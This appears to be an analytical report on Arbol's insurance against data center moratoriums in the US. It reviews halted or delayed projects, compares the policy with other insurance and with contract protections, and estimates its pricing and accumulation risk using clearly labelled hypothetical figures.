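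Officials can also prevent a developer from withdrawing. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the company Balico asked to withdraw its plan for a data center campus with a 3,500-megawatt gas plant. The county's supervisors voted 5–2 to reject the withdrawal and then 6–1 to refuse the rezoning, which kept Balico from simply resubmitting the plan.

### Peculiar's moratorium and ban

Peculiar, Missouri, came closest to meeting a moratorium trigger. In April 2024, its Board of Aldermen voted 6–0 to rezone land for a $1.5 billion data center by Diode Ventures. Residents objected to the expected noise, the effect on property values, and confidentiality agreements that hid who would use the building. In October, the board unanimously removed data centers from the town's zoning code, which blocked the project.

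Gutierrez classifies the Peculiar case as a zoning ban, but the study's source list includes an August 2024 North Cass Herald article reporting that the town had imposed a 100-day moratorium on data centers. The town adopted the ban by October 22, at most 82 days after the moratorium began.

Under a policy with a 90-day waiting period, Diode's claim would have depended on the wording. If the ban replaced the moratorium, the moratorium ended before the 90th day and Diode would have received nothing, despite losing the whole project. If the moratorium formally remained in effect for its full 100 days, Diode could have argued that it passed the 90th day in November. Diode would not have needed this argument if the policy counted the ban as a continuation of the moratorium. With a 60-day waiting period, Diode might have collected before the ban, depending on when in August the moratorium began.

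### Lawsuits and elections in Virginia

Amazon's project in Warrenton also failed after officials had approved it. The town council granted a special-use permit in February 2023 by 4 votes to 3, against the advice of its planning commission. A civic group, Citizens for Fauquier County, sued over the permit and emails the town had withheld. A judge's order delayed the project for at least a year. By the end of the November 2024 election, voters had removed every council member who supported the data center. The new council reversed the approval, and a Virginia court ruled that the permit was illegal.

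A year's delay would have outlasted a 90-day or 180-day waiting period. The obstacle to a claim would have been that a judge had stopped a single project over a permit dispute. Amazon could have pointed out that courts are part of the government and that Reinsurance News describes the policy as covering "government action." The insurer would probably have replied that it had not agreed to insure a defective permit.

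Lawsuits can also delay a project that the local government still supports. Prince William County, Virginia, approved the rezoning for the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway, a campus planned by QTS and Compass Datacenters. Neighbors who opposed the project filed at least three lawsuits, which led to a long delay. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, but the plaintiffs appealed. The project made up more than a third of the $64 billion in Data Center Watch's first survey.

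### Refusals

In August 2025, the commissioners of Monroe County, Georgia, voted 5–0 against rezoning land for a data center worth about $6 billion, after several hundred residents came to the meeting. The county took up a moratorium later that year, while rewriting its rules. The developer's loss came before the moratorium, so a policy that paid only if a moratorium halted the project would have paid nothing.

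A project can continue after a refusal. In San Marcos, Texas, the planning commission rejected a $1.5 billion data center in March 2025. In August, the council failed to reach the supermajority needed to approve it. The developer returned with stricter limits on water use, and the council refused it again in February 2026. The developer spent 11 months seeking approval, but no single government order stopped the project for that whole period.

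Other developers have recovered from a refusal, as in Santa Clara. Fortune reports that construction of the $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a local vote against it. An insurer that paid on the first refusal would sometimes pay for a project that went ahead. It could add a waiting period, but then it would need to know whether the developer was still seriously seeking approval.

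### How many disrupted projects involved a moratorium?

The published data don't allow a reliable estimate of the share of projects stopped or delayed without a moratorium. Data Center Watch's public summary for 2025 combines moratoriums with lawsuits and other opposition, and its summaries for 2026 give no breakdown by cause.

The first survey describes 16 projects that were stopped or delayed. None of the descriptions mentions a moratorium, but Peculiar, Missouri, had one, so at least 1 of the 16 projects faced a moratorium. That share is a poor guide to 2026 because most of the local moratoriums came after the survey ended.

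Carbon Direct's categories also don't show what share of the projects moratoriums stopped or delayed. The study classes 14 projects as stalled, but the causes include court orders, elections and unresolved rezonings as well as moratoriums. If moratoriums had stalled all 14, the share would be about 30%. It could be even higher, because the study also found that some developers withdrew after a moratorium, and it presumably counts their projects as withdrawn. The categories also add up to 47 projects instead of 46, perhaps because one that the study excluded for its date remained in the totals.

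More recent figures from Relae cover only canceled projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local opposition stopped 16 data centers in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. The figures have no category for moratoriums, but they would leave out any project waiting for a moratorium to end. Some of the five withdrawals may also have followed a moratorium.

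Another reason to expect a low share is that many of the projects are in Virginia, where local governments have no power to adopt moratoriums. Virginia had 11 of the 46 projects in Carbon Direct's data and nine of the 16 in Data Center Watch's first survey. Opponents there have relied on refusals, lawsuits and elections instead. Developers in Virginia face a great deal of local opposition, but Arbol's policy would cover little of the resulting loss unless the state imposed a halt or a county adopted one unlawfully.

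SemiAnalysis found that local moratoriums would delay only three projects, which also suggests that the share is small. Dividing three by Data Center Watch's 106 would not give a meaningful percentage, because the two counts cover different projects and periods.

### Rules that raise costs without stopping work

Governments can also allow data centers but make them more expensive. An August 2026 order by Pennsylvania's Governor Shapiro, who had previously championed investment in AI, may do this. Claims Journal mentions the order just after the temporary halts in New York and Texas, but doesn't call it a halt.

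Tighter oversight can mean more studies, more disclosure or stricter permit conditions. At Carbon Direct's figure of $12 million per megawatt, a 100-megawatt data center in Pennsylvania would cost $1.2 billion. If new permit conditions added 3%, the developer would pay another $36 million. Moratorium insurance would pay the developer nothing, although a short moratorium could easily have cost it less.

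These costs matter especially in Pennsylvania because local officials there, as in Virginia, can't lawfully adopt a moratorium. To limit a data center, they have to refuse it or bargain over its design. In East Whiteland, a township outside Philadelphia, the developer of a proposed 1.7-million-square-foot data center cut the plan to 1.5 million square feet before it advanced. Carbon Direct values data center space at $1,750 per square foot, so the developer gave up about $350 million worth of building. Because it also avoided the cost of building that space, it lost only the profit it expected to make there.

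Other places have imposed conditions after a fight over one project. San Marcos restricted the use of drinking water for cooling within two months of its final refusal to approve a data center. The next developer there may have to pay for recycled water or a different cooling system. That expense would be permanent, whereas moratorium insurance pays for a delay.

A strict review can also stop a project if officials never finish it. A state that asks for another study every few months can delay a project for a year without ordering anyone to stop. A parametric policy could cover this if it paid whenever an agency took more than, say, 180 days to decide on a complete application. But officials could keep the 180 days from starting by declaring the application incomplete.

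## Other insurance and contracts that deal with delay

When Arbol launched its policy, Jha said there had been "no way to transfer" the risk of a halt until then. According to Claims Journal, this was because ordinary commercial policies pay only after physical damage and political risk insurance usually protects against foreign governments that seize property. Jha is mostly right about ordinary policies, but some insurers sell political risk cover in the US, and lenders could already insure themselves against a borrower's default.

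### One project halted for a year

Suppose a developer has drawn $1 billion of a construction loan at 7% a year and still needs several county permits. The county adopts a one-year moratorium, and work soon stops. Nothing on the site is damaged. Over the year the developer pays $70 million in interest, $15 million to its contractor for idle crews and $25 million to its tenant for late delivery, a total of $110 million. These figures are invented, and so are the Arbol policy terms in the last row, which are the same as in the earlier examples.

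| Protection | Usual trigger | Payment to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's risk insurance with delay cover | Physical damage to the unfinished building or its materials | Nothing |
| Business interruption insurance | Physical damage, or an order closing the property because of damage nearby | Nothing |
| Political risk insurance on common terms | Seizure of property, political violence or a government's breach of contract | Probably nothing |
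| Political risk insurance that names permit halts | A government act listed in the policy | The proven loss, up to the limit |
| Credit insurance bought by the lender | The borrower's failure to repay | Nothing, since the lender collects |
| Descartes's parametric cover | A measured natural hazard | Nothing |
| Arbol's policy | A moratorium lasting more than 90 days | $20 million |

### Builder's risk insurance

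Builder's risk insurance covers damage to a building under construction and to the materials and equipment for it. A developer can add delay-in-start-up cover, which pays for lost income or continuing interest when such damage makes the building open late. If a fire destroyed the project's transformers and delayed its opening by six months, this cover could pay much of the $35 million in extra interest, but it would pay nothing if a moratorium caused the same delay.

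Wilde (2026), a partner at the law firm Bracewell, writes in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty* that developers often negotiate this cover "as an afterthought." Wilde also advises policyholders to check whether their insurance excludes losses caused by regulation.

A claim would be harder to settle if a moratorium followed a fire. Delay cover generally pays for the time that a reasonably quick repair would take. If the repair needed six months but the county refused a permit for a year, the insurer would probably pay for only six months, because many policies exclude extra time caused by laws on construction.

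Some insurers cover delay without damage. Zurich's data center package includes limited cover for extreme weather, according to Construction Executive's *Risk Management for Data Center Construction and Operation* (2026). Insurers have also sold delay cover for force majeure events on large projects, including risks the industry once considered uninsurable. Such a policy could have listed a moratorium among the events.

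RT Specialty's *Contractors face tough time covering construction delays* lists late approvals among the frequent causes of late construction projects, along with design errors and changes to the plans, and reports that insurance rarely offers a straightforward solution. Insurers probably avoid covering late approvals because the developer's own application may have caused the delay, which is less of a problem with a moratorium.

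### Business interruption insurance

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a business loses after covered damage to its property. An unfinished data center has no income to replace.

Many of these policies also have a "civil authority" clause, which typically pays for a few weeks if a government order bars people from the insured property because of damage nearby, for example when police close a street after an explosion. A moratorium doesn't bar the developer from its land and isn't a response to nearby damage.

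Thousands of businesses claimed under these clauses after officials ordered them to close in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Most US courts sided with the insurers because the virus had not physically damaged the property. A developer with a moratorium claim would have an even weaker case, since it could still enter its site.

### Political risk insurance

Political risk insurance is the best evidence against Jha's claim. NAIC's *Political Risk Insurance* (2025), a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, lists new laws and regulations among the events this insurance can cover. Insurers could provide nearly $4 billion of this cover in 2025. A policy generally costs about 1% of its limit per year and can last several years for a large infrastructure project.

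Some of these insurers also cover projects in the US. Kosek and Breuler, writing for the law firm Anderson Kill in 2025, advised American renewable energy developers to consider political risk insurance and argued that it may pay out when regulators impede a project. They quote Dan Riordan of the insurer MSIG USA, who estimates that three-quarters of demand comes from the developing world but sees strong interest "even in North America."

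In June 2026, four months before Arbol's launch, an article in Construction Executive recommended the same insurance for data centers, but focused mainly on government interference with construction materials. Kosek was also one of its three authors, so it is not independent support. Neither article names a US policy that covered a halt on permits, and their examples of actual cover come from Mali and Sri Lanka.

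Political risk policies also commonly exclude good-faith regulations that apply to a whole industry and serve a public purpose, and most county moratoriums would fit that description. Cover for expropriation, the seizure of property by a government, often requires the owner to lose control of its investment for many months, but a developer halted by a moratorium still owns its site.

A developer would therefore need an insurer to write special terms. If an insurer agreed to cover a county's suspension of permits, a $100 million policy at the usual 1% would cost $1 million a year. It could pay up to $100 million of the $110 million loss, five times the payout from the hypothetical Arbol policy, but the developer would have to prove its losses. The 1% is a general figure for policies that mostly cover other events, and an insurer would probably charge far more in a county where people were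 already arguing about data centers.

Developers of offshore wind farms had reason to want such insurance before data center developers did. On April 16, 2025, the federal government ordered Empire Wind, a project off New York, to stop work. It reversed the order on May 19, but by then the developer had paid for barges stranded in port. In December 2025 the government issued stop orders to five wind farms under construction, putting $12.1 billion of project finance at risk, according to PFI's *Political soccer* (2026).

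Unlike most data center moratoriums, these orders stopped work on particular sites, so they would be easier to cover under a political risk policy. But Empire Wind's halt lasted only 33 days, so it would have ended before a 90-day waiting period did. Neither account mentions an insurance payout.

Title insurers sell something closer to local zoning cover, a zoning endorsement that a lender can ask for. It pays if the insurer was wrong about what the zoning allowed on the day it issued the policy, but it doesn't cover changes the county makes later.

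Lenders can also buy credit insurance, which pays when a borrower defaults, generally whatever the reason, so it can cover a default that follows a moratorium. But it pays only after the default, which is too late to help the developer. Alex Wolfson of the broker Marsh also says that credit insurers are starting to reach their limits on data center loans, according to Insurance Business' *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*.

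Jha's claim of "no way to transfer it" is therefore too strong. A developer with a good broker might have negotiated special terms. But no earlier US policy designed for local moratoriums is publicly known, and a ready-made product saves each developer from negotiating its own terms.

### Descartes's cover for natural hazards

In January 2026, nine months before Arbol launched its moratorium insurance, Descartes Underwriting launched parametric insurance for data centers. It pays when a natural disaster delays construction, even if nothing is damaged.

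The product covers up to 20 hazards, including floods, tornadoes and extreme heat. In the US, the $140 million limit applies to earthquakes and hurricanes. Descartes measures the event at or near the site. A flood policy pays according to the depth of the water there, and a tornado policy according to the tornado's strength and its distance from the data center.

Descartes would pay the halted developer nothing because no hazard has occurred, although a $140 million payout would more than cover the developer's $110 million loss. If a hurricane stopped work for two months and the county then adopted a moratorium, the developer could claim on both policies, but it would need to check that the Arbol policy still paid when the site was already idle.

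Descartes can also pay more for a worse event, because a deeper flood usually does more harm. The only comparable measure of a moratorium's severity is its length, but Arbol's policy reportedly pays the same amount however long the halt lasts.

### Who bears the cost under the contracts

Contracts determine who pays for a delay. For the halted project, the lease, the construction contract and the loan matter most.

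Lenders rely on rent from the tenant's lease for repayment. Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the Data Center Boom*, warn that a delay with an outside cause can let the tenant terminate the lease. The same delay can also endanger a backstop, which is a large technology company's promise to support a financially weaker tenant.

A force majeure clause can protect the developer by postponing the delivery date. If the moratorium counted as force majeure under the lease, the developer would not owe the tenant $25 million for being late. But courts in New York read these clauses narrowly. The state's highest court ruled in *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* that a clause excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event, so a clause listing only storms, strikes and war probably wouldn't cover a moratorium. Kosek and Breuler advise companies to add political risks,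 such as changes in government policy, to the list.

The construction contract probably has a similar clause. Under English law, force majeure traditionally gives a contractor more time but no more money, according to Watson Farley & Williams, and many US contracts work the same way. The contractor would then bear the $15 million cost of its idle crews. But if the developer ordered the contractor to stop, the contract would usually make the developer pay.

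Interest continues in either case. With favorable clauses in both contracts, the developer's loss would fall from $110 million to $70 million, all of it interest. More time would not give the developer the cash to pay that interest. CMS's *Force Majeure in International Construction Contracts 2* similarly notes that when a company builds a project and operates it for a fixed term, extending the term lets the company earn more at the end but does not solve an immediate shortage of cash.

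A tenant can also use force majeure against a developer, as Oracle may do in New Mexico. Oracle is the main tenant of Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45-gigawatt campus due to open in 2028. A unit of the investment firm Blue Owl is developing the campus. In September 2026, Natarajan and colleagues reported that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice so it could postpone payments if the project ran late.

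If the two companies agree that a force majeure event has affected the project's power commitments, Oracle could start paying rent three years later. It would still pay other costs in the meantime and would owe rent for the full lease term once payments began. Oracle's spokesperson called such notices commonplace and said they do not by themselves establish a delay. Blue Owl said the notice did not change the companies' financial commitments.

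A three-year postponement could be very expensive for a developer, even if the developer eventually received all the rent. Interest on the $1 billion loan in the example would total $210 million over those years. At a discount rate of 8%, rent that arrives three years late is worth about a fifth less. Arbol's policy probably wouldn't help with such a delay, because the reported event concerns power supply, not a moratorium.

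### Aon's surety program

Utilities usually require a developer to provide financial security before connecting to the grid, in case the developer abandons the project after the utility has started building substations or power lines. In November 2026 the broker Aon launched a program that lets developers provide this security through surety bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *Aon Launches Surety Program for US Digital Infrastructure* (2026). A surety bond is an insurer's promise to pay the utility if the developer fails to meet its obligations.

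The bond replaces cash or a bank's letter of credit. Aon has seen security requirements of about $5 million to $300 million, many of them between $20 million and $100 million. If the halted developer had replaced a $50 million cash deposit with a bond, it would have $50 million more to spend during the moratorium, less the cost of the bond. That would cover more than eight months of interest, longer than the $20 million insurance payout would.

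But the bond does not cover the developer's losses. If the developer abandoned the project because of the moratorium and still owed the utility $50 million, the insurer would pay the utility and normally demand the money back from the developer. Aon's announcement does not mention moratoriums. The developer would have to check its agreement with the utility to see whether a moratorium would postpone its payments.

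### The shortage of data center insurance

Data centers have become so expensive that insurers struggle to cover even ordinary risks such as fire and storms. A single site can now have $20 billion to $30 billion of property to insure, and S&P Global expects that insurers will lack the capacity to cover the largest projects in full. The rating agency AM Best has warned that data centers will need an unprecedented amount of property insurance, according to *Data centers' insurance needs 'may be difficult to meet,' report says* (Frank, 2026).

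Insurers are expanding to meet this demand. Recamara's *Marsh launches $10 billion property exchange for data center risk* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Marsh launched Stratus, which combines money from 30 providers to offer up to $10 billion of cover for an operating data center. That is a third to a half of the value of the largest sites. Marsh's Nimbus program offers up to $2.7 billion for data centers under construction in the UK and Europe. Allianz Commercial expects the worldwide market for data center insurance to more than double to $24 billion by 2030 (*Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks*, 2026).

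The broker Willis says that some data centers have too much insurance, because owners ask for more cover without properly calculating what they could lose (Rosanes, 2026, *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says*). A fire is unlikely to destroy every building on a large campus, so an owner may not need to insure the full $30 billion. But lenders may want full cover. Techstrong.it reports that insurers sometimes base their limits on modeled losses instead of the full cost of rebuilding, and that some investors have walked away because partial cover left them too exposed.

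Blackstone and KKR, two of the largest private investment firms, are among those declining some AI-linked debt because it lacks comprehensive insurance, according to an EnterpriseAM summary of a Financial Times report. The summary mentions the risks of natural disasters and interruptions to water and power. Jonathan Hatzor of Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages, said a 45-minute power failure could wipe out half a year's revenue. Moratorium insurance would not cover any of these risks.

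### Would moratorium cover change a lender's decision?

In August 2026, *Data Center Backlash Fogs Finance Picture For New Projects* (Goldberg 2026) reported that many lenders would not provide money until they were more confident that developers could overcome local opposition. "It's really become a project delivery risk, and therefore it's a credit risk," said Ammad Waheed, a real estate lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright.

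Lenders usually respond by waiting for permits. Karen Fang of Bank of America looks for projects that have all their permits and the support of nearby residents, according to Idaho Business Review's *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026). The developer CyrusOne can use part of its $9.7 billion credit facility for new construction, but only once all permits and leases are in place. A lender with that rule avoids most of the risk that Arbol insures, because many moratoriums don't stop a project that has all its permits.

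Developers never take some controversial projects to a lender. QTS did not seek bank financing for its part of the Digital Gateway in Virginia, and has since canceled that part.

The insurance could matter more when a lender is willing to finance a project that still needs some permits, such as a campus built in phases. In the example, interest costs the developer $17.5 million during the 90-day waiting period. A $20 million payout would then cover interest until about the middle of the seventh month, and the developer would have to cover the remaining $32.5 million for the rest of the year. A lender that wanted the policy to cover all the interest after the waiting period would need a $52.5 million payout.

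Even that would not remove the lender's main risk, which is that the developer never finishes the data center. The $20 million payout is only 2% of the $1 billion loan, and a half-built data center may sell for much less than the debt. Kevin Curtin of JPMorgan told Reuters that builders must show before each withdrawal that they still meet the loan's conditions. A developer without a required permit may therefore be unable to borrow the rest of the money it needs, even after a payout.

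Lenders also have alternatives, such as requiring the developer to keep a year's interest in reserve, asking a parent company for a guarantee, or charging a higher rate. A senior banker at a foreign lender told Reuters that investors are becoming comfortable pricing the risk of cancellation because they expect demand for computing to remain high. They also favor states that welcome data centers, though the Texas pause showed how quickly a state's position can change.

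Robert Hartwig, who directs a risk management center at the University of South Carolina, is more optimistic. He told Bloomberg that the policy could do much to calm "increasingly jittery investors," but would be hard to introduce quickly because each location needs different terms. The policy is most likely to persuade a lender that already expects the project to be finished and mainly worries about several months of unpaid interest.

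## Whether moratorium risk can be priced

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate the chance that it will pay a claim. Arbol has not published its method, but a standard formula calculates that chance from the length of the policy, the share of moratoriums that outlast a given waiting period, and the rate at which governments impose moratoriums. The length is in the contract, and past moratoriums give a rough estimate of the share. The rate is much harder to estimate because it rose several-fold within a year.

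### The basic calculation

Suppose an insurer expects r moratoriums a year at a site, sells a policy lasting T years, and thinks that a share s of moratoriums will outlast the waiting period. During the policy it expects r × T × s moratoriums long enough to trigger a payout. If moratoriums occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one such moratorium is:

1 − exp(−rTs)

Here exp(−rTs) is the chance that none occurs. The expected cost is the chance of a payout multiplied by the payout.

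With invented values of r = 0.08 (about one moratorium every 12 years), T = 2, s = 0.8 and a $20 million payout, the insurer expects 0.08 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.128 long moratoriums during the policy. The chance of a payout is about 12%, slightly less than 12.8%, because a site could have two long moratoriums in two years and this policy would pay only once. The expected cost is about $2.4 million, before expenses and profit.

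The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of payout | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 12% | $2.4 million |
| Moratorium rate doubles to 0.16 | 23% | $4.5 million |
| Moratorium rate halves to 0.04 | 6% | $1.2 million |
| A longer waiting period lowers s to 0.5 | 8% | $1.5 million |
| Only one moratorium in four stops the insured project, and the policy requires this | 3% | $0.6 million |

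Doubling the rate nearly doubles the average cost of claims. An insurer that needs 35% of the premium for expenses and profit would charge $3.7 million. If the true rate is 0.16, it will pay an average of $4.5 million in claims on each policy and lose money even before paying its brokers or staff.

The last row shows how much the price depends on the policy's wording. Most local moratoriums stop very little construction, so a policy that pays only when the insured project stops could cost a quarter as much as one that pays whenever the county adopts a moratorium. An insurer can't set a reliable price until it has settled that wording.

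Several governments can also impose a moratorium on the same site, and the rates at which they do so add up. A rate of 0.08 might consist of 0.04 for the town, 0.02 for the county and 0.02 for the state. The state's rate matters most to an insurer with many policies, because a statewide moratorium can trigger several of them at once.

### Estimating the rate

Bommarito's inventory lists 130 moratoriums from the first four months of 2026, an annual rate of 390. That is more than six times the 2025 total, though the inventory may have missed more of the earlier ones. If the rate at the example site had risen by the same factor, from 0.08 to 0.53, the expected cost would have risen from $2.4 million to $11.4 million. An insurer that had relied on the 2025 record would have charged about a fifth of what it needed.

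To calculate a moratorium rate, the insurer also has to decide which places to count. The US has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 390 moratoriums a year is a rate of 1%. But most of those places will never receive a data center proposal. If developers were active in only 1,000 of them, and all the moratoriums were there, the rate would be 39%. The right figure for a particular site is probably between these two, a range too wide to price from.

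Statewide halts have an even shorter record. No state imposed one in 2023, 2024 or 2025, which gives 150 state-years without an event. A statistical rule of thumb holds that if something has not happened in n trials, its true rate is unlikely to exceed 3/n, which here is 2% a year. Then New York and Texas acted in 2026, a rate of 4%. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*, also mention a pause already in place in Oregon, which would make it 6%. The rule of thumb failed because it assumes that the future will resemble the past and that states act independently.

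An insurer could look at politics instead of the historical record. Eleven states besides Maine were considering statewide moratorium bills in the spring of 2026, according to Chen and colleagues. Counting bills would have given some warning about New York but none about Texas, where the legislature was not due to hold a regular session until 2027 and Governor Abbott did not need a bill to act.

Election forecasts would not have helped much in Texas either. According to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026), nobody considered the Texas governor's race close a month before the vote. In October, Thomas's employer Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, had profiled ten close races in other states. Texas has more planned data center capacity than those ten states combined.

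Thomas counts nine states whose current or incoming governor has imposed a pause or pledged to. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) counts 12 elected governors who support a ban or moratorium. One of the 12 is a Republican, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who has proposed putting a temporary pause in the state's 2027 budget. Thomas and Data Center Watch probably classify some promises differently.

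A campaign promise of a moratorium is only weak evidence that an insurer will have to pay. Data Center Watch warns that such promises don't automatically become enforceable policies. In Ohio, Amy Acton wants a "conditional moratorium" until data centers meet requirements such as using union labor and supplying their own energy. She hasn't said whether she would impose it by executive order, and Republicans control both chambers of the legislature. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants "a pause on all new construction," which is much closer to the event that Arbol reportedly covers.

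The insurer would have to judge each state separately. If it gave Ohio a 50% chance of a halt, a 50% chance that the halt would meet the policy's definition and an 80% chance that it would outlast the waiting period, the chance of a payout would be 20% and the expected cost $4 million. These percentages are invented, but an underwriter's would also be based largely on judgment. Another underwriter could reasonably arrive at half or twice that cost.

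### Accumulation

An insurer that knew the right rate could still fail if too many claims arrived together. This can happen when many policies are exposed to the same event, which is called accumulation. Suppose an insurer has sold 50 policies that each pay $10 million, the limit on Arbol's wildfire cover, and each has a 10% chance of paying over the next year. The insurer expects to pay $50 million however the projects are distributed.

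The standard deviation of total claims, a measure of how far they typically fall from their average, depends heavily on where the projects are. For one $10 million policy with a 10% chance of paying out, it is $10 million × √(0.1 × 0.9), or $3 million. If the 50 risks are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $3 million × √50, or about $21 million. But suppose the projects are in five states, ten in each, and only a statewide halt can trigger the policies. Each state then works like a single $100 million policy with a standard deviation of $30 million. If the five states are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $30 million × √5, or about $67 million.

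| | 50 independent risks | Ten policies in each of five states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $50 million | $50 million |
| Standard deviation | $21 million | $67 million |
| Chance of no claims | 0.5% | 59% |
| Chance of claims of $100 million or more | 2.5% | 41% |
| Chance of claims of $200 million or more | Less than one in a million | 8% |

With a 59% chance of no claims each year, the insurer would have about a one in five chance of going three years without a claim if it kept renewing the same policies. It could easily conclude that its prices were too high, lower them to win customers, and then have to pay $100 million or $200 million in the fourth year.

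Real portfolios would include both local and statewide risks. But an insurer could realistically have ten policies in one state, because developers want to build in the same few places. Texas has 88.4 of the 158.6 gigawatts planned in Thomas's nine states, and about 23% of planned capacity nationwide. If an insurer's 50 policies were distributed like planned capacity nationwide, 11 would be in Texas and about three each in Ohio and Georgia.

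A statewide halt might not trigger every policy in the state. New York's order spared projects that had all their permits, and Thomas considers the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction less exposed because the governors' promises concern new construction. An insurer can therefore reduce accumulation by selling to projects at different stages. It can also limit the cover it sells in any one state. With five policies in each of ten states, the standard deviation in the example would fall from $67 million to $47 million.

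Spreading policies across states reduces risk less if the states act together. On November 3, governors who had promised pauses won in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas. In the extreme case, a national change of mood determines whether all 50 policies are triggered or none are. The standard deviation is then $150 million, and a bad year costs $500 million.

A federal moratorium would have the same effect. Data Center Watch found that 61 of the 393 congressional winners it analyzed support some form of ban or moratorium at the federal, state or local level. That is far from a majority, and the Trump administration favors data centers, so a federal halt is unlikely in the next two years. An insurer selling five-year policies would still have to consider it.

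### What capital would cost

An insurer needs money in reserve for bad years, and whoever provides it wants a return. To be 99% certain of paying all its claims, the insurer in the example needs about $100 million if the risks are independent and $200 million if they are grouped in five states. Premiums should cover the $50 million of expected claims, so investors have to provide the remaining $50 million or $150 million, approximately. If they want 10% a year for the risk, that adds $5 million to premiums for the independent risks and $15 million for the grouped ones, although each policy has the same 10% chance of paying in both cases.

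According to Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer*, investors in parametric catastrophe bonds have received an average of 2.4 times their expected losses, compared with 3.2 times for catastrophe bonds that cover proven losses. For parametric bonds on US hazards other than earthquakes, the average is 3.5 times. The two-year moratorium policy has an expected cost of $2.4 million, so if investors wanted 2.4 or 3.5 times that amount, the premium would be $5.8 million or $8.4 million. The higher figure is 42% of the payout, and few developers would pay it. But both figures are probably too high, because catastrophe bonds usually cover rarer events, for which investors tend to want higher multiples.

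Investors accept lower returns on earthquake bonds partly because earthquakes diversify portfolios full of hurricane risk. Moratorium risk would do the same, since a governor's order doesn't depend on the weather, but it is less useful to investors who also own technology shares. On November 5, two days after the election, the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% as investors expected tighter regulation, according to Stock and Thornton. A pension fund that backed moratorium insurance could lose money on its shares and the insurance for the same reason.

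Reinsurers already have a great deal of data center risk. According to Artemis' *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective* (2026), Gianfranco Lot, who heads property and casualty underwriting at the reinsurer Swiss Re, said in September 2026 that insurers pass on 80 to 85% of these very large risks to reinsurers, so the concentration "already exists in reinsurers' portfolios." Lot said some insurers were arranging separate reinsurance for data centers, which helps everyone see where the risks are.

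Reinsurers may not know their total exposure to a single site. In Intelligent Insurer's *Why reinsurers may be underestimating their data centre exposure*, Luke Wedmore of the insurer MS Amlin says that a reinsurer can back several insurers that each cover the same data center. Antonin de Benoist of Allphins, which sells software that tracks such exposures, adds that property policies identify a building, while political risk policies identify only the customer. The two types of policy are hard to match, especially when a developer uses a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, as Google did in Indianapolis. Both men work for companies that benefit from better exposure data, but the problem they describe is plausible.

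Moratorium insurance adds a different kind of concentration. A single letter from the governor could halt two Texas campuses 400 miles apart, too far for one fire to damage both. A reinsurer would have to add up its exposure by state and county as well as by site, and include credit insurance and surety bonds, because a long halt could cause defaults that trigger them too.

These reinsurers were mainly discussing fires, storms and cyberattacks, and none of them mentioned moratoriums. In *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, S&P Global Ratings expects insurers to expand cautiously even in those better-known risks because they have little data on past losses. On December 1, Willard (2026) reported in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* that specialists in insurance-linked investments think capital markets can take on data center risk, although problems of pricing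 and concentration remain. That is encouraging for data center insurance in general, but it is little evidence of whether the same investors would cover the risk of county boards imposing moratoriums.

### Jha's comparison with climate risk

Jha says Arbol's work on extreme weather gives him confidence in pricing political risk. "It's not that dissimilar to what we have done in climate risks," he told Bloomberg. He also said Arbol has stayed profitable while covering hazards that many mainstream insurers consider uninsurable.

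Moratorium risk is partly comparable to weather risk. For both, Arbol uses local data to estimate the risk in one place, then pays a fixed sum if a defined event occurs. Both risks also change over time. Climate change, for example, makes old weather records less reliable. Weather claims also arrive together, because one hurricane can damage thousands of homes. An insurer that has learned to limit its exposure to a single storm could limit its exposure to a single state in the same way.

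But insurers have much less data on moratoriums than on weather. Arbol says it prices its weather policies using records from sources such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NASA and the European Space Agency. The US record of Atlantic hurricanes begins in 1851. A weather station with 50 years of daily rainfall records gives an insurer more than 18,000 readings for one site, while most counties have never voted on a data center moratorium.

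Parametrix sells insurance against technology outages, which people often cause, and prices it from about ten years of data, according to Insurance Times. Because it monitors hundreds of data centers, it has thousands of data center-years of data. Arbol would need years to collect comparable data on moratoriums, and by then today's moratoriums might be a poor guide to new ones.

Weather also has physical causes that scientists can model. Warm seas strengthen hurricanes, for example, and forecasters can test their models every season. Arbol's data on water supply and grid capacity measure some causes of opposition, but people decide how to respond to a shortage. Two counties with the same aquifer can vote differently because one has a new commissioner. Politicians also copy each other, so a moratorium in one county can prompt another in the next, a kind of influence that weather models don't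 need to account for.

If Jha's account of Arbol's profits from weather insurance is right, they suggest that the company can design parametric policies and control its exposure. They don't show that it can predict votes, and no moratorium policy has been on sale long enough to test whether it can.

Besides changing politics and better community relations, Jha says the spread of bans is not a worry because "there's a lot [of data centers] that do get built." That is true, with 56.7 gigawatts under construction, but an insurer can lose money even if most projects go ahead. In the two-year example, a policy sold for $2.4 million breaks even when 88% of projects never trigger a payout. At 80%, the insurer pays out an average of $4 million per policy.

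Jha gave no figures to show that community relations are improving. Pew's surveys suggest otherwise, since the share of Americans who think data centers are bad for nearby residents rose sharply between January and August 2026. Developers may well be doing better work in individual towns, but a county board can adopt a moratorium because a nearby project was handled badly.

### Hartwig on the benefit and the slow rollout

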